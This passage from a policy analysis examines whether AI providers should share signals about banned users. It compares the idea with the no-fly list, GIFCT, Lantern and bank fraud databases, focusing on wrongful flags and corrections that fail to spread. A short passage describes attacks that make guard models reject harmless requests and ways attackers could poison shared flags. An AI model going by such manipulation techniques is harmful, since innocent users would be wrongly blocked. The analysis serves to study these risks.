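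The central database exported its entries to separate lists, including the State Department's visa lists and lists used by Canada and Australia. Officials quickly took Ibrahim off the no-fly list. But on 31 January the State Department revoked her student visa, and in March she could not board a flight back to the United States. She had still not been allowed to return when the court ruled nine years later.

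Two visa officials emailed about a stack of pending revocations, including Ibrahim's, that contained "virtually no derogatory information". They didn't have time to contact each FBI agent to find out why each person was under investigation, so they decided to treat the opening of an investigation as sufficient. This is like an AI provider automatically blocking a user whom another provider flagged, instead of treating the flag as a lead, because checking it would be too much work.

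The court did not find that the faulty form caused the revocation. The agent had meant to enter Ibrahim in the central database, though not on the no-fly list, and the officials' email refers to the investigation. The government kept secret its grounds for some of the later entries about her. The case therefore doesn't prove that every obstacle she faced came from one mistake.

The Ibrahim case shows how hard it is to remove a mistake from linked lists. The court noted that correcting the central database would not automatically have deleted the copies already sent to other agencies. It doubted that the government had traced "the error and all of its echoes". The government removed Ibrahim from the central database in September 2006, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May 2007, and the trial record does not explain why.

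Ibrahim had asked for a correction in 2005. About a year later, the government wrote to her that it had modified any of her records that it found needed changing, but it didn't tell her whether it had found an error. The agent learned of his mistake eight years after making it, when lawyers questioned him under oath. The court ordered the agencies to search every list, delete or correct the faulty entry, and swear that they had done so.

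### Google's restrictions in February 2026

Google's OpenClaw bans show on a smaller scale how a flag might spread between one company's services. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that some people connected to Antigravity, Google's AI coding platform, to use Google's models through it. Around 12 to 14 February, many of them found that Google had disabled their access for violating its terms of service. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they had received no warning email and had no obvious way to appeal, and that some were subscribers paying $250 a month.

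Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" but acknowledged that some of the users had not known they were breaking the rules, and promised them a way to regain access. It is debatable whether their bans were false positives, because they had broken a rule. But "malicious" was a poor description of people who had misunderstood the terms of their subscription, and another provider that received only that word could have mistaken them for hackers.

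Reports differ on how far the restrictions went. Some users wrote on X and Y Combinator's discussion boards that they had lost their entire Google accounts, which can include years of email and photographs. Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that it had cut access only to Antigravity, and Mohan said Gmail, YouTube and Photos still worked.

One user then posted a screenshot of an email from Google saying that it had disabled their Google account. PiunikaWeb noted that the email cited a policy violation but did not mention OpenClaw. The blogger DeepakNess (2026) pointed to another user who said Google had banned their whole account after they connected Gmail to OpenClaw, although they had not used Antigravity with it. Even if both users did lose their accounts, Google could have closed them for something unrelated, or a separate automated system could have reacted to an unfamiliar program reading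 their email. On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring the restricted accounts.

The OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*, an entry in an AI incident database, says that the restrictions affected broader Google accounts "in some cases". The entry's text is AI-generated and accompanies a list of news articles, so counting it as separate confirmation from an international organisation would repeat the mistake of A's reviewer.

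If the users' reports are accurate, some people lost their email because of a violation in a coding tool. Such a loss would also matter if providers shared flags, because a person needs a working email address to learn of a ban at another provider and appeal it.

### Deliberate false flags

Someone can also get an innocent person flagged on purpose, and sharing gives attackers more reason to try. If five providers copy one another's bans, the same attack makes the person lose five accounts instead of one.

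An attacker could file false complaints against a user, as the operators who targeted the dissident Hui Bo claimed to have done on X, or misuse a service with stolen credentials to get the account's owner flagged. Attackers can also manipulate detectors. Most research on attacks against guard models, which are AI models that screen content for safety, concerns harmful material that gets past them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) instead studies attacks that make a guard model reject harmless requests.

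A member of an exchange could also submit false signals. In 2015, two former Kaspersky employees accused the company of doing this, telling Reuters that it had secretly tricked rivals' antivirus programs into treating clean files as malicious. They said that Microsoft was a target partly because many smaller security companies followed it. Kaspersky denied the accusation and said that an unknown party had manipulated its own software in November 2012 into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

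Nobody has proved the accusation publicly, but both sides said that companies had reason to trust the shared data and that an outsider could exploit that trust. Security executives told Reuters that the damage was hard to measure because antivirus programs produce false positives for many reasons. An AI provider that found a wrongful ban would likewise struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

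Antivirus companies could examine the suspicious file itself, but a provider that receives a poisoned signal about a person usually has only an identifier and a reason code.

### Corrections that miss some copies

Suppose provider A discovers its mistake and restores the account. It then has to tell every recipient, and each recipient has to find the signal and undo whatever it did in response. If each of four recipients independently does this correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about one person in three would still be banned somewhere after A cleared them.

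Withdrawing a mistaken flag is harder if recipients have passed it on, because the provider that issued it may not know who else received it. It is also harder if private set intersection has hidden the matches from that provider. A single list that every provider checked each time would avoid most of these problems, but it would not reverse decisions that providers had already made.

Those decisions are the hardest part to undo, because deleting A's signal does not delete the ban B recorded when it closed the researcher's account. If B also shares its bans, it may send the researcher's details back to A, which would then receive its own corrected mistake as a new warning from another company.

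## Shared databases on social platforms: GIFCT and Lantern

The obvious defence against a cascade is for each recipient to decide for itself how to act on a signal, and social platforms already run two large exchanges on that principle. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has a database of hashes of terrorist material. Lantern, a programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry group, lets companies share signals about child sexual abuse. Lantern is the closest precedent for sharing flagged-user signals, because some of its signals identify accounts.

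### How GIFCT's database works

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database at the end of 2016 and founded GIFCT in 2017. According to the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), executives had been reluctant because they worried that people disagree about what counts as terrorist speech and that governments would want to use a central list. The companies changed their minds after attacks in Paris and Brussels, when European legislators threatened to pass laws unless they acted voluntarily.

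When a member finds a terrorist video on its service, it computes a hash of the file and adds the hash to the database with labels describing the content. Other members hash what their own users upload and look for matches. Members share neither the file nor any information about the uploader.

The database accepts cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file, and perceptual hashes, which also match files that look alike. PDQ, a common perceptual hash, reduces an image to 256 bits. Recompressing the image changes only a few of them, so the program counts two images as a match if only a few bits differ.

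At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). They represented about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts), or roughly six hashes per item. Footage connected with a killing in Udaipur, India, accounted for almost 120,000 hashes, and footage of the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, for about 91,000. People repost such clips in many altered versions, which probably explains most of the repetition.

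Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Whatever they add has to fit GIFCT's categories. About 92% of hashes have a label for the type of behaviour involved, and these break down as follows:

| Behavioural label | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
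| Imminent credible threats | 2.1% |

The largest category also depends most on context. A clip can glorify an attack when a supporter posts it, serve as evidence in a human rights group's archive, or appear in a news report, and its hash can be the same in each case.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven had joined that year, including Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox, while X, a founding member, had left to focus on its internal safety work. Members must let users appeal moderation decisions, publish transparency reports and commit publicly to respecting human rights. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that have connected or are connecting to its database, and Anthropic isn't among them.

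### What members do with a match

A match does not automatically trigger action on another member's platform. In GIFCT's diagram of the process, the platform sends matching content to a human reviewer and then applies its own policies. But GIFCT also says that it does not dictate how members use hashes or enforce their rules. Each company can therefore reach a different decision from the others, but it could also decide in advance to delete every match, so the policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at a particular user's post.

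There is little public evidence about what members do in practice. The hash-sharing chapter of GIFCT's 2025 report does not give the number of matches, the share that led to removal or the share a person reviewed. The closest evidence comes from a feedback tool that lets a member record whether it agrees with another member's hash. About 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of 2025, the same share GIFCT (2025) had reported a year earlier. Most of the feedback was favourable.

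For about 98% of hashes, the database doesn't show whether a second company has ever agreed with the first. This doesn't prove that members copy one another, since a reviewer can check a video carefully without filling in a feedback form. The favourable feedback can't be generalised to these hashes, because members chose which hashes to comment on.

### Content cartels

Douek uses the term *content cartels* for arrangements like GIFCT's, in which platforms cooperate to remove content or people from their services without adequate oversight. Unlike members of ordinary cartels, the platforms cooperate openly, and the public often welcomes it. Douek objects that these arrangements make it even harder to hold platforms to account for moderation decisions that were already hard to challenge.

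Douek bases the argument on how cooperation between platforms spread from one problem to the next. Platforms first cooperated against child sexual abuse images, which are relatively easy to define and harmful in any context. Critics raised concerns about central blocking lists, but most people accepted the lists because the harm was so serious and the category so narrow. Companies and politicians then cited that system's success when proposing a similar one for terrorist material, which is much harder to define. By 2020, people were proposing shared systems for foreign influence campaigns, fake videos and hate speech.

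Even the narrow category has produced a mistake. In 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that lists abuse images for companies to block, added the cover of the Scorpions album *Virgin Killer* to its list. Internet providers blocked the Wikipedia page showing it, and most British users could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia. The foundation withdrew the listing within days. The mistake was unusually easy to notice because it affected a famous website and anyone could look up the album cover, neither of which would be true if a private person's account were wrongly listed.

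Douek wants platforms to keep cooperating, because influence campaigns can run across dozens of them at once and competition alone won't stop them. The US congressman Ro Khanna proposed a consortium so that a bad actor could not be "kicked off Facebook and just go open an account on Twitter", which is almost exactly the argument for sharing flagged users. But Douek argues that shared systems need outside oversight that protects individual rights, and that supporters tend to promise this at the start and then fail to provide it.

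GIFCT can answer that its members share a limited set of serious material, keep their own rules and exchange no user data. This distinguishes it from a cartel that imposes one standard, but it doesn't address the accountability criticism, because outsiders still can't find out how often listed items were lawful or how often members restored content after a match.

### Objections from civil society and GIFCT's changes

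Human rights and digital rights groups have pressed GIFCT about outside scrutiny for years. Several, including Human Rights Watch, wrote to its new director in July 2020 with concerns about transparency and government influence. They also worry about the removal of correctly labelled videos, because footage by attackers and armed groups can be the best evidence of a crime, and platforms can remove the copy an investigator needs. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch found that about 11% of the social media content it had cited as evidence in its reports had disappeared. That figure covers removals of every kind, so it doesn't show how much GIFCT's database contributed.

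An outside audit would be difficult even if every member welcomed one, because GIFCT does not store the original files. Each member keeps its own files for a limited period and then deletes them. Some members withdraw the corresponding hashes when they do this, but others may not. An auditor could check a recent hash by asking the company that added it, but the company may have already deleted the files behind some older hashes.

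In 2020, GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility, and published it in 2021. According to GIFCT (2022), the assessment was meant to identify GIFCT's actual and potential effects on human rights, including beneficial ones, and to recommend changes.

The most visible change since then is in the categories of material the database covers. It originally included only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list of organisations linked to Al-Qaida and ISIS. GIFCT (2021) noted that this excluded the manifesto that a gunman posted before killing 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The companies had chosen this narrow scope because they could agree on it. In December 2022, GIFCT (2022) published new rules that let members add manifestos by attackers who belong to no known terrorist organisation. GIFCT presents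 the expansion partly as a way to address a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism generally.

Widening the list made it fairer but, as Douek warned, also moved the database further from the narrow category that had made sharing acceptable. The more ideologies the database covers, the more often members have to judge a document's purpose.

Changes to governance took longer. Discord and Twitch won election to GIFCT's board for 2026, a change GIFCT links to the 2021 assessment. Before then, the board's recent members were Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. The new seats give smaller platforms representation, but the board's members are still all companies. Academics, civil society groups and governments sit on a separate committee that advises the board.

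In 2024, researchers from START, a consortium that studies terrorism, also led a review of the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says the review recommended ways to improve transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025. The 2% feedback rate and the number of distinct items barely changed that year.

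The database has also attracted at least one accusation of deliberate abuse. According to the Open Rights Group wiki page *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, the adult website FanCentro claimed in court documents that its rival OnlyFans had placed hashes of its performers' content in the database.

### What Lantern shares

Lantern began in 2023 after a two-year pilot. It runs on Meta's ThreatExchange, whose data fields AI providers could reuse to share signals about flagged users. A company that finds child sexual exploitation on its service can upload a signal for the other participating companies. The signal may be a hash, a web address, a keyword, a prompt that someone used to generate abuse images, or account information such as a username or email address. BSR, which also assessed Lantern, notes that signals can include a person's name, date of birth and contact details.

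Accounts make up a small and shrinking share of the total. The figures below come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and *Lantern Transparency Report 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at the end of the year | 26 | 31 |
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals with account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
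| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Signals removed | 21,504 | 44,210 |

Account signals fell by 87%, but the total number of signals more than tripled because companies uploaded far more web addresses and hashes. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline by encouraging companies to upload several pieces of information about each offender, which would make a match more likely.

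The number of accounts that recipients acted against also fell by about two-thirds, even though more companies reported results. The Tech Coalition cautions that companies report voluntarily and are still changing how they count, so the yearly totals are minimums and hard to compare. One signal can also lead a company to act against several accounts. When the file-sharing service MEGA reviewed a link that Meta had shared, it found abuse material and closed four associated accounts. Dividing the number of accounts by the number of signals would therefore not measure how accurate the signals were.

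The individual cases are stronger evidence that the programme works. In one, signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to the Facebook account of a man in Britain who appeared to be coercing boys into producing sexual images and seemed to be head coach at a children's football academy. Police arrested him. In another, Meta's signals helped the payments company Block identify 18 Cash App accounts connected with suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Block could see the payments but would have struggled to connect them to abuse without Meta's information about the people involved.

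### The checks on Lantern's members

Lantern has stricter rules than GIFCT about what a recipient does with a signal. Participants must review it and may act on it only if they find a breach of their own policies. BSR describes the expected review as manual. The Tech Coalition says Lantern does not facilitate automated enforcement.

The rules also let a company upload a signal only if it concerns a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, complies with the law and the company's published privacy terms, and is necessary and proportionate. The uploader must give the type of violation, its severity and whether the company has reviewed it.

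Companies must apply to join, and since 2024 they have had to confirm that they have staff to review signals manually and investigate cases. Every year, participants complete training, a survey about their legal obligations and an assessment of how they protect the data. They must also keep an appeals process for users and remove signals that no longer apply. In 2024, one of the 26 companies failed to meet the requirements and left the programme. In 2025, all 30 companies due to complete the requirements did so.

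These checks have consequences, but they mostly show that a company has the right procedures. A survey can confirm that a company employs reviewers, but not whether a reviewer read the evidence before closing a particular account. BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers as the programme matured. Auditors or researchers could check directly whether reviewers had read the evidence.

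The way most companies connect to Lantern may also discourage automatic blocking. In 2025, 22 participants used its web interface, where a staff member looks at the signals, and only five used an automated connection. The Tech Coalition plans to help more companies automate uploading and matching, which could save reviewers tedious searching but would also make it easier to act on matches in bulk.

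Since 2025, Lantern has required uploaders to take extra care to verify the basis for sharing a signal when the suspected offender is a child, and the Tech Coalition helps them send it only to the company directly concerned. Banks and payment companies joined through a pilot with a separate database, where they received only cases with a confirmed financial element from technology companies and couldn't send signals back.

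### Lantern's missing error figures

Lantern measures its success by the number of accounts, pieces of content and web addresses that recipients act against. These measures exclude signals that turned out to be wrong, accounts restored after an appeal, and innocent people whom a recipient investigated and cleared, so every published measure would rise if participants became less careful.

The closest figure to an accuracy rate comes from a 2024 pilot between two unnamed platforms. The first had noticed offenders who posted abuse material and told other users to contact them under particular usernames elsewhere. It sent those usernames to the second platform, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them. This suggests that precise signals based on strong evidence can be very useful. The other 26.5% were not necessarily false, since some of the accounts may have been inactive or have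 left no evidence on the second platform. Some of the actions the second platform took may also have been mistaken, and the Tech Coalition did not report how many of those users appealed.

The removal figures don't show how many signals were wrong either. Companies removed 453 account signals in 2025, but they may remove a signal because it was wrong or because its retention period had ended. The Tech Coalition then keeps only the date and the type of signal. This protects the people concerned, but nobody can later count how many of them a company had accused by mistake. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so a recipient that discovers an error can leave feedback but has to rely on the uploader to correct it.

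Even a small error rate would matter because the accusation is so serious. If 1% of the account signals in 2025 were wrong, companies would have falsely linked about 70 accounts to child sexual abuse.

One of the Tech Coalition's cases shows how a recipient can corroborate a signal. Meta shared signals about a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to be coercing girls into making abuse material. Some of the signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had closed before receiving them, so those closures were independent evidence against the accounts. An exchange that recorded the date and basis of each decision could show which decisions were independent.

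### The father whose photographs Google flagged

A case outside Lantern shows that a company can be wrong even about child abuse images, the category on which platforms agree most. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022 that a San Francisco father, whom she identified only as Mark, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed them up to Google. Two days later, Google closed his account, and he lost his email, his photographs and the phone number he had through Google's mobile service.

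The pictures were new, so they couldn't have matched a hash of known abuse material. Google's software had classified them as possible abuse, a human reviewer had agreed, and Google had reported Mark to the authorities. The San Francisco police obtained his Google data with a warrant, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to reach Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked.

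Mark appealed again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. The company stood by its decision, telling the Times that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs and that a later review had found another video it considered problematic, showing a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Hill also found a father in Houston who had lost his account in a similar way and whom the police had also cleared.

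Suppose Google had shared Mark's email address through an exchange, labeled as belonging to a producer of abuse images. A recipient that followed Lantern's rules would have searched his account on its own service. If it found nothing, it would have left him alone, and Google's mistake would not have spread. But if Mark had also backed up his photographs there, its reviewers would have seen the same pictures without knowing that a nurse had requested them, and they could easily have made the same mistake. A separate review helps only if the new reviewer can learn something the first one didn't know.

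Mark's case also shows that an exchange would need a way to pass on a correction when the company that shared the signal refuses to make one. The police had cleared Mark, but under rules like Lantern's, only Google could have withdrawn the signal.

### Wrongful bans at Meta

In July 2025, the BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. More than 100 people had told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, although the BBC could not establish how many were right. In June, Meta had acknowledged a technical error that suspended Facebook groups, but it denied a wider problem with accounts.

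Some people got their accounts back only after a journalist contacted Meta, which suggests that the ordinary appeal process had failed them. Official complaints data can't show how common this was. Appeals Centre Europe, the dispute body that struggles to get content from platforms in suspension cases, ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That figure includes cases that users won because the platform sent the centre nothing to review.

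Meta is one of Lantern's most active participants. No public evidence suggests that it shared any of these mistaken accusations, and it may have reviewed its uploads much more carefully than its ordinary bans. But there is no published way for someone Meta banned by mistake to find out whether it also sent Lantern a signal about them.

### Hashes of files and judgements about people

When a platform matches a hash, it has the matching file on its own service, so a reviewer can open the file and disagree with the company that listed it. Another reviewer can repeat the check later if the platform keeps the file. The hash doesn't show why someone posted the file, and a perceptual hash sometimes matches the wrong image, but in both cases a reviewer can examine the file itself.

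A user flag is a judgement about a person, based on evidence the recipient usually can't see. Lantern therefore requires the recipient to find a violation on its own service before acting on a flag. This works for social platforms because the account normally has a history of posts, messages and contacts to examine.

AI providers would often receive signals about people who had just applied for an account. The security researcher's second provider, for example, would have no conversations to review. It could refuse the researcher because of the first provider's judgement, which Lantern's rules would not allow, or open the account and monitor its use more closely. Only the second option gives the researcher an independent decision, but it also gives a real abuser some time on the new service.

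Lantern's manual review also depends on a low volume of signals. Its participants shared 6,941 account signals in all of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned that many accounts in under three hours on average. If AI providers shared every ban, recipients could not investigate them as Lantern requires, and would probably block accounts automatically regardless of the rules.

Apparent child sexual exploitation also seldom has an innocent explanation that the reviewer can't see, though Mark's case was an exception. Requests to AI providers about malware or pathogens often do, so an exchange that covered them would likely produce many more cases like his.

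AI providers can still use the existing systems for their original purposes. GIFCT's hashes could help them recognise terrorist videos that users upload, and the Tech Coalition plans a Lantern group for companies that offer AI services. Social media companies supplied all 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse material in 2025. Every signal was a web address, mostly for services that digitally undress people in photographs. An AI provider can block such a link or prompt without deciding anything about the person who sent it.

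## Shared fraud databases in banking and payments

Lantern's rule of separate review works poorly for new applicants because the recipient has no history to examine. Banks face this problem daily, and many check fraud databases to see what other firms have recorded about an applicant. In Britain, an ombudsman's published rulings on complaints about these records show how firms use them and what happens when an entry is wrong.

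### Cifas, ChexSystems and MATCH

Cifas, a British not-for-profit membership organisation, runs the National Fraud Database. Its members file *markers*, which link a person's details to a suspected fraud. ChexSystems, a US company, keeps records of accounts that banks closed, usually over an unpaid overdraft or suspected fraud. MATCH, which Mastercard recently renamed MATCH Pro, lists merchants whose *acquirer*, the bank that processes their card payments, has terminated their card processing.

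| | Cifas | ChexSystems | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Nearly 800 members, including banks, insurers, retailers and telecoms firms | US banks and credit unions | The acquirer that ended the contract |
| What the filer needs | Reasonable grounds to believe in a fraud, with clear, relevant and rigorous evidence | Its own reason for closing the account | One of 13 listed reasons |
| Who may look | Members, and in some cases the police | Banks and credit unions assessing a customer | Acquirers and payment providers |
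| How long an entry lasts | Up to six years | Five years | Five years |
| Who can remove it | The filer, or Cifas after a review | The filer, or ChexSystems after a dispute | The acquirer that filed it, on very few grounds |
| What the listed person may lose | Bank accounts, mortgages, phone contracts | Current accounts | The ability to take card payments |

Cifas has the most demanding test. Under its *National Fraud Database Principles*, the conduct must also fit a defined type of case, and the member must normally have refused or ended a product because of the fraud. Members must file every case that meets the test, and only members that file can search. The records can include addresses, financial details and device identifiers, according to Cifas' *Information for Consumers*, and members may also check them when hiring staff.

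ChexSystems has no comparable common test, so a small unpaid overdraft and a cheque fraud can both put someone on file for five years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, has penalised banks for failures in their reporting. In 2017 it fined JPMorgan Chase $4.6 million after finding that the bank lacked adequate procedures to keep its reports on current accounts accurate and had failed to tell customers the results of their disputes. In 2024 it ordered TD Bank to pay $28 million over reporting errors, including reports on deposit accounts that the bank knew or suspected fraudsters had opened. Consumer-reporting law at least lets people see and dispute their ChexSystems file.

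In 2016, the CFPB also urged the 25 largest retail banks to offer accounts that customers can't overdraw. These accounts let a bank accept someone with a poor record while limiting what it could lose. AI providers can similarly give a doubtful applicant a weaker model or fewer requests.

Acquirers have less room for judgement with MATCH. They usually have to list a merchant they terminate for cause, according to TheFinRate's *Chargeback Monitoring Programs* (2026), a post on a payments blog. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) also require them to screen merchants before signing them and to keep records of the investigation. One ground for listing is too many *chargebacks* (card payments reversed after a customer disputes them). According to the trade magazine The Green Sheet, the merchant's chargeback ratio must exceed 1.5%, with at least $5,000 in Mastercard chargebacks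 over the previous three months. The magazine expects the rule's clearer wording to reduce mistaken listings and prompt more challenges, because merchants can now check the numbers.

Getting off the list is much harder. According to The Green Sheet, an acquirer typically removes a merchant only if it has fixed a failure to protect card data or was listed by mistake. A shop that had too many chargebacks in spring and solved the problem by summer therefore stays on the list for five years. Mastercard does not check the entries, so a merchant that disputes its entry has to persuade the acquirer that closed its account. Meanwhile, most other acquirers will turn the merchant down.

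### What Cifas prevents

Cifas members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025 and prevented £2.4 billion of fraud, or about £5,400 per case, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Cifas has an interest in a high figure because it offers the database to its members. The estimates also vary. Cifas told the consumer organisation Which? that markers had prevented £1.6 billion of fraud in 2022, while a UK Parliament written answer put the total for that year at £1.3 billion. Any such figure depends on how much fraudsters would have taken from firms that knew nothing about them, which nobody can observe.

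The database probably prevents a lot of fraud, though the total is uncertain. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Legitimate Interests Assessment* argues that fraudsters work at volume across industries, looking for any organisation with a weakness. A warning from a phone company can therefore help a bank that would otherwise see only a plausible application. Abusers who move between AI providers behave similarly, although a provider's loss from one bad account is usually harder to measure in money.

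More than half of the 2025 cases were identity fraud, in which the name on the application often belongs to a victim. Cifas lets members record these victims as innocent parties, so that other firms make extra checks before opening an account in their name. An exchange between AI providers could likewise record the owner of a stolen API key as an innocent party, because a system with only one kind of flag would treat the owner and the thief alike.

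### Money mules and wrong markers

A *money mule* is someone who lets criminals move money through their account, sometimes without realising it. Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (Cifas, 2026). People under 30 accounted for 57% of these cases, and people under 21 for 17%. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, which Cifas' director of intelligence has named as one reason for the rise in fraud cases generally.

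Like chatbot conversations about malware, money mule cases are hard to judge because guilt depends on what the person knew. A bank can see that stolen money arrived in an account, but not whether the holder believed a friend's story about it. In one complaint, *DRN-6046885 (2026)*, the payments company Revolut had filed a fraud marker against a customer after another bank reported two payments totalling £475 as fraudulent. The customer said he had let a friend use his account because the friend couldn't use his own card, but he had no proof. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms, declined to ask Revolut to remove the marker, and the customer took the case to an ombudsman.

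A firm needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to justify a marker, but not proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ombudsman Millington explained this standard in *DRN-6276539* in 2026, when she let Barclays keep a marker. In *DRN-5778011*, the ombudsman Quinn told the payments company Monese to remove one because she found too little evidence that the customer knew the money was fraudulent, although she thought his "friends" were involved in something improper.

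When a customer complains, the firm has to hand over much more than the database contains. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* asks for fraud reports from other banks, recordings of calls with the customer, and account statements going back six months before the disputed payments. The firm must also explain why it thinks the customer took part in the fraud and was not an innocent party. An appeal body for AI bans would need a similar right to see the conversation and the provider's reasoning.

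Which?'s *Some banks wrongly closing customer accounts in more than three in 10* reports that the ombudsman service disagreed with TSB in more than half of complaints about Cifas markers in both 2018–19 and 2019–20. TSB replied that wrong judgements were "highly exceptional" and that it had one of the lowest numbers of reported cases among the banks listed. That could be true, because the ombudsman's figures, like Anthropic's appeal figures, don't give the share of all markers that were wrong. But they show that TSB's own review had often let through markers that the ombudsman would not accept.

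Many people can't complain because they don't know about the marker. The consumer group Which? found that firms don't tell people when they file one, and that markers don't appear on credit reports. Firms give customers a general notice that they may share data, but people have to request their records from Cifas to find out about a particular marker.

Asking Cifas may not be enough to trace a marker. In *DRN-5955961*, Lloyds had closed a customer's business accounts, and its records showed a marker from a bank where he said he had never had an account. Cifas had told him it had no marker under the details he gave. Despite such obstacles, the Financial Ombudsman Service says it hears from "thousands of people" who are unhappy about a marker.

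A person who finds a Cifas marker against their name has to start with the firm that filed it, then ask Cifas for a review. They can also complain to the data protection regulator or the ombudsman, but the ombudsman only considers complaints against financial firms, not Cifas itself. Retailers and phone companies also file markers, so some people may not be able to use the ombudsman.

### Refusing someone on a marker alone

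Cifas' leaflet for consumers says that a member who finds a record "must not simply reject" an application or close an account, and must investigate further. AI providers that share flags would probably adopt a similar rule.

According to the leaflet, the purpose of that investigation is to confirm that the personal data on the application is correct. Read narrowly, this requires a bank only to check that the applicant is the person named in the marker. That would catch matching errors, but the bank could comply without checking whether the accusation is true.

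The published principles that bind members are looser. They require members to interpret the data proportionately, according to their "own risk appetite", and the public summary of the principles doesn't forbid refusing someone because of a marker. In June 2018, Cifas (2018) published a guest post by Nick White of TruNarrative, a company that sold fraud-checking software. White welcomed a change to the database's handbook that let members decline applicants automatically, but he also asked how members could show that a manual review would reach the same decision.

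At least one lender uses that flexibility. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *How automated fraud decisioning helps car finance companies* describes how Advantage Finance, a car lender that processes more than a million applications a year, automated more of its refusals based on matches in the Cifas database. Applications needing a manual decision fell by 40%. The company also reported fewer false matches against good customers, so automation may have helped some innocent people. But LexisNexis sells the software, and it doesn't report how many of the automatic refusals were wrong.

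Customers invoked the rule in two cases decided in early 2025. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5035591*, a long-standing Santander customer had opened a savings account and moved just over £200,000 into it. Santander then found a marker that another bank had filed against him and his company the year before, and closed his accounts. It told him it would reconsider if the marker were removed, so the marker was evidently decisive.

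The customer argued that Cifas didn't allow members to close an account just because of a warning. The ombudsman, Sharon Kerrison, held that Santander had been "entitled to take action solely based on what Cifas said" and didn't have to investigate whether the other bank was right. She had looked at the circumstances behind the marker and noted that the disputed money had gone into one of the customer's Santander accounts, which gave the bank some reason of its own for concern, but the principle she stated did not depend on that. Santander paid him £100 because it had given him poor information about how to access his money.

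The investigator who first considered the complaint thought the marker was probably correct because the filer had kept it in place after the customer asked for its removal. This resembles the circular confirmation between providers A and B, since the investigator treated the filer's refusal to withdraw the accusation as evidence for it.

TSB closed the account of a man with two markers. The filer of one then changed it to record him as a victim of identity theft, but the other remained. In *DRN-4938196*, Kerrison reached the same conclusion in almost the same words. The man said he couldn't receive his wages and had to borrow cash, while a second bank had listened to his explanation and offered to reopen his account. Members can therefore investigate a marker, but TSB did not have to.

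Ombudsmen decide cases on their facts, so another might rule differently. Santander responded differently to a similar case after a newspaper took it up, according to *banks and fraud markers*, a MoneySavingExpert forum discussion that quotes the newspaper's column. Santander had closed a customer's accounts because of a marker that another bank had filed by mistake. It reopened them, refunded £223 in lost interest and offered £150.

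Applicants have stronger protection when the law gives them a right to the service. UK residents who meet certain conditions are entitled to a basic bank account, which large banks can refuse only in limited circumstances, such as when opening it would be unlawful. Barclays refused one to a student who had a marker from another firm, and gave the ombudsman its reasons in confidence. In *DRN-6142538* (March 2026), the ombudsman found that Barclays hadn't shown that it had checked whether its information was correct. She told the bank to reconsider the application, let him open the account if he still needed it and pay him £100.

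The Barclays and Santander cases differ in what the bank owed the person. Santander could rely on another firm's word because it was free to choose its customers, while Barclays had to investigate because it had to justify a refusal. AI providers are in Santander's position with nearly all their users, so a rule that only tells them not to rely on a flag alone could have very little effect.

Cifas has a stricter rule for its separate Intelligence Service, which carries information that members can't share through its other databases. Members must always find reasons beyond these reports before deciding about a customer, according to Cifas' *Intelligence Service Legitimate Interests Assessment*. Cifas thus treats the main database as strong enough to act on and the intelligence reports as leads. AI providers could similarly distinguish flags backed by documented evidence from unreviewed classifier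 flags.

### Section 314(b): sharing without a central list

US banks can also share suspicions directly with each other, and Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act protects them from being sued for it. Sharing is voluntary and needs no central database. A bank that notices money moving in a suspicious pattern can ask the bank at the other end what it knows about the customer.

Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) sets out four conditions for the protection:

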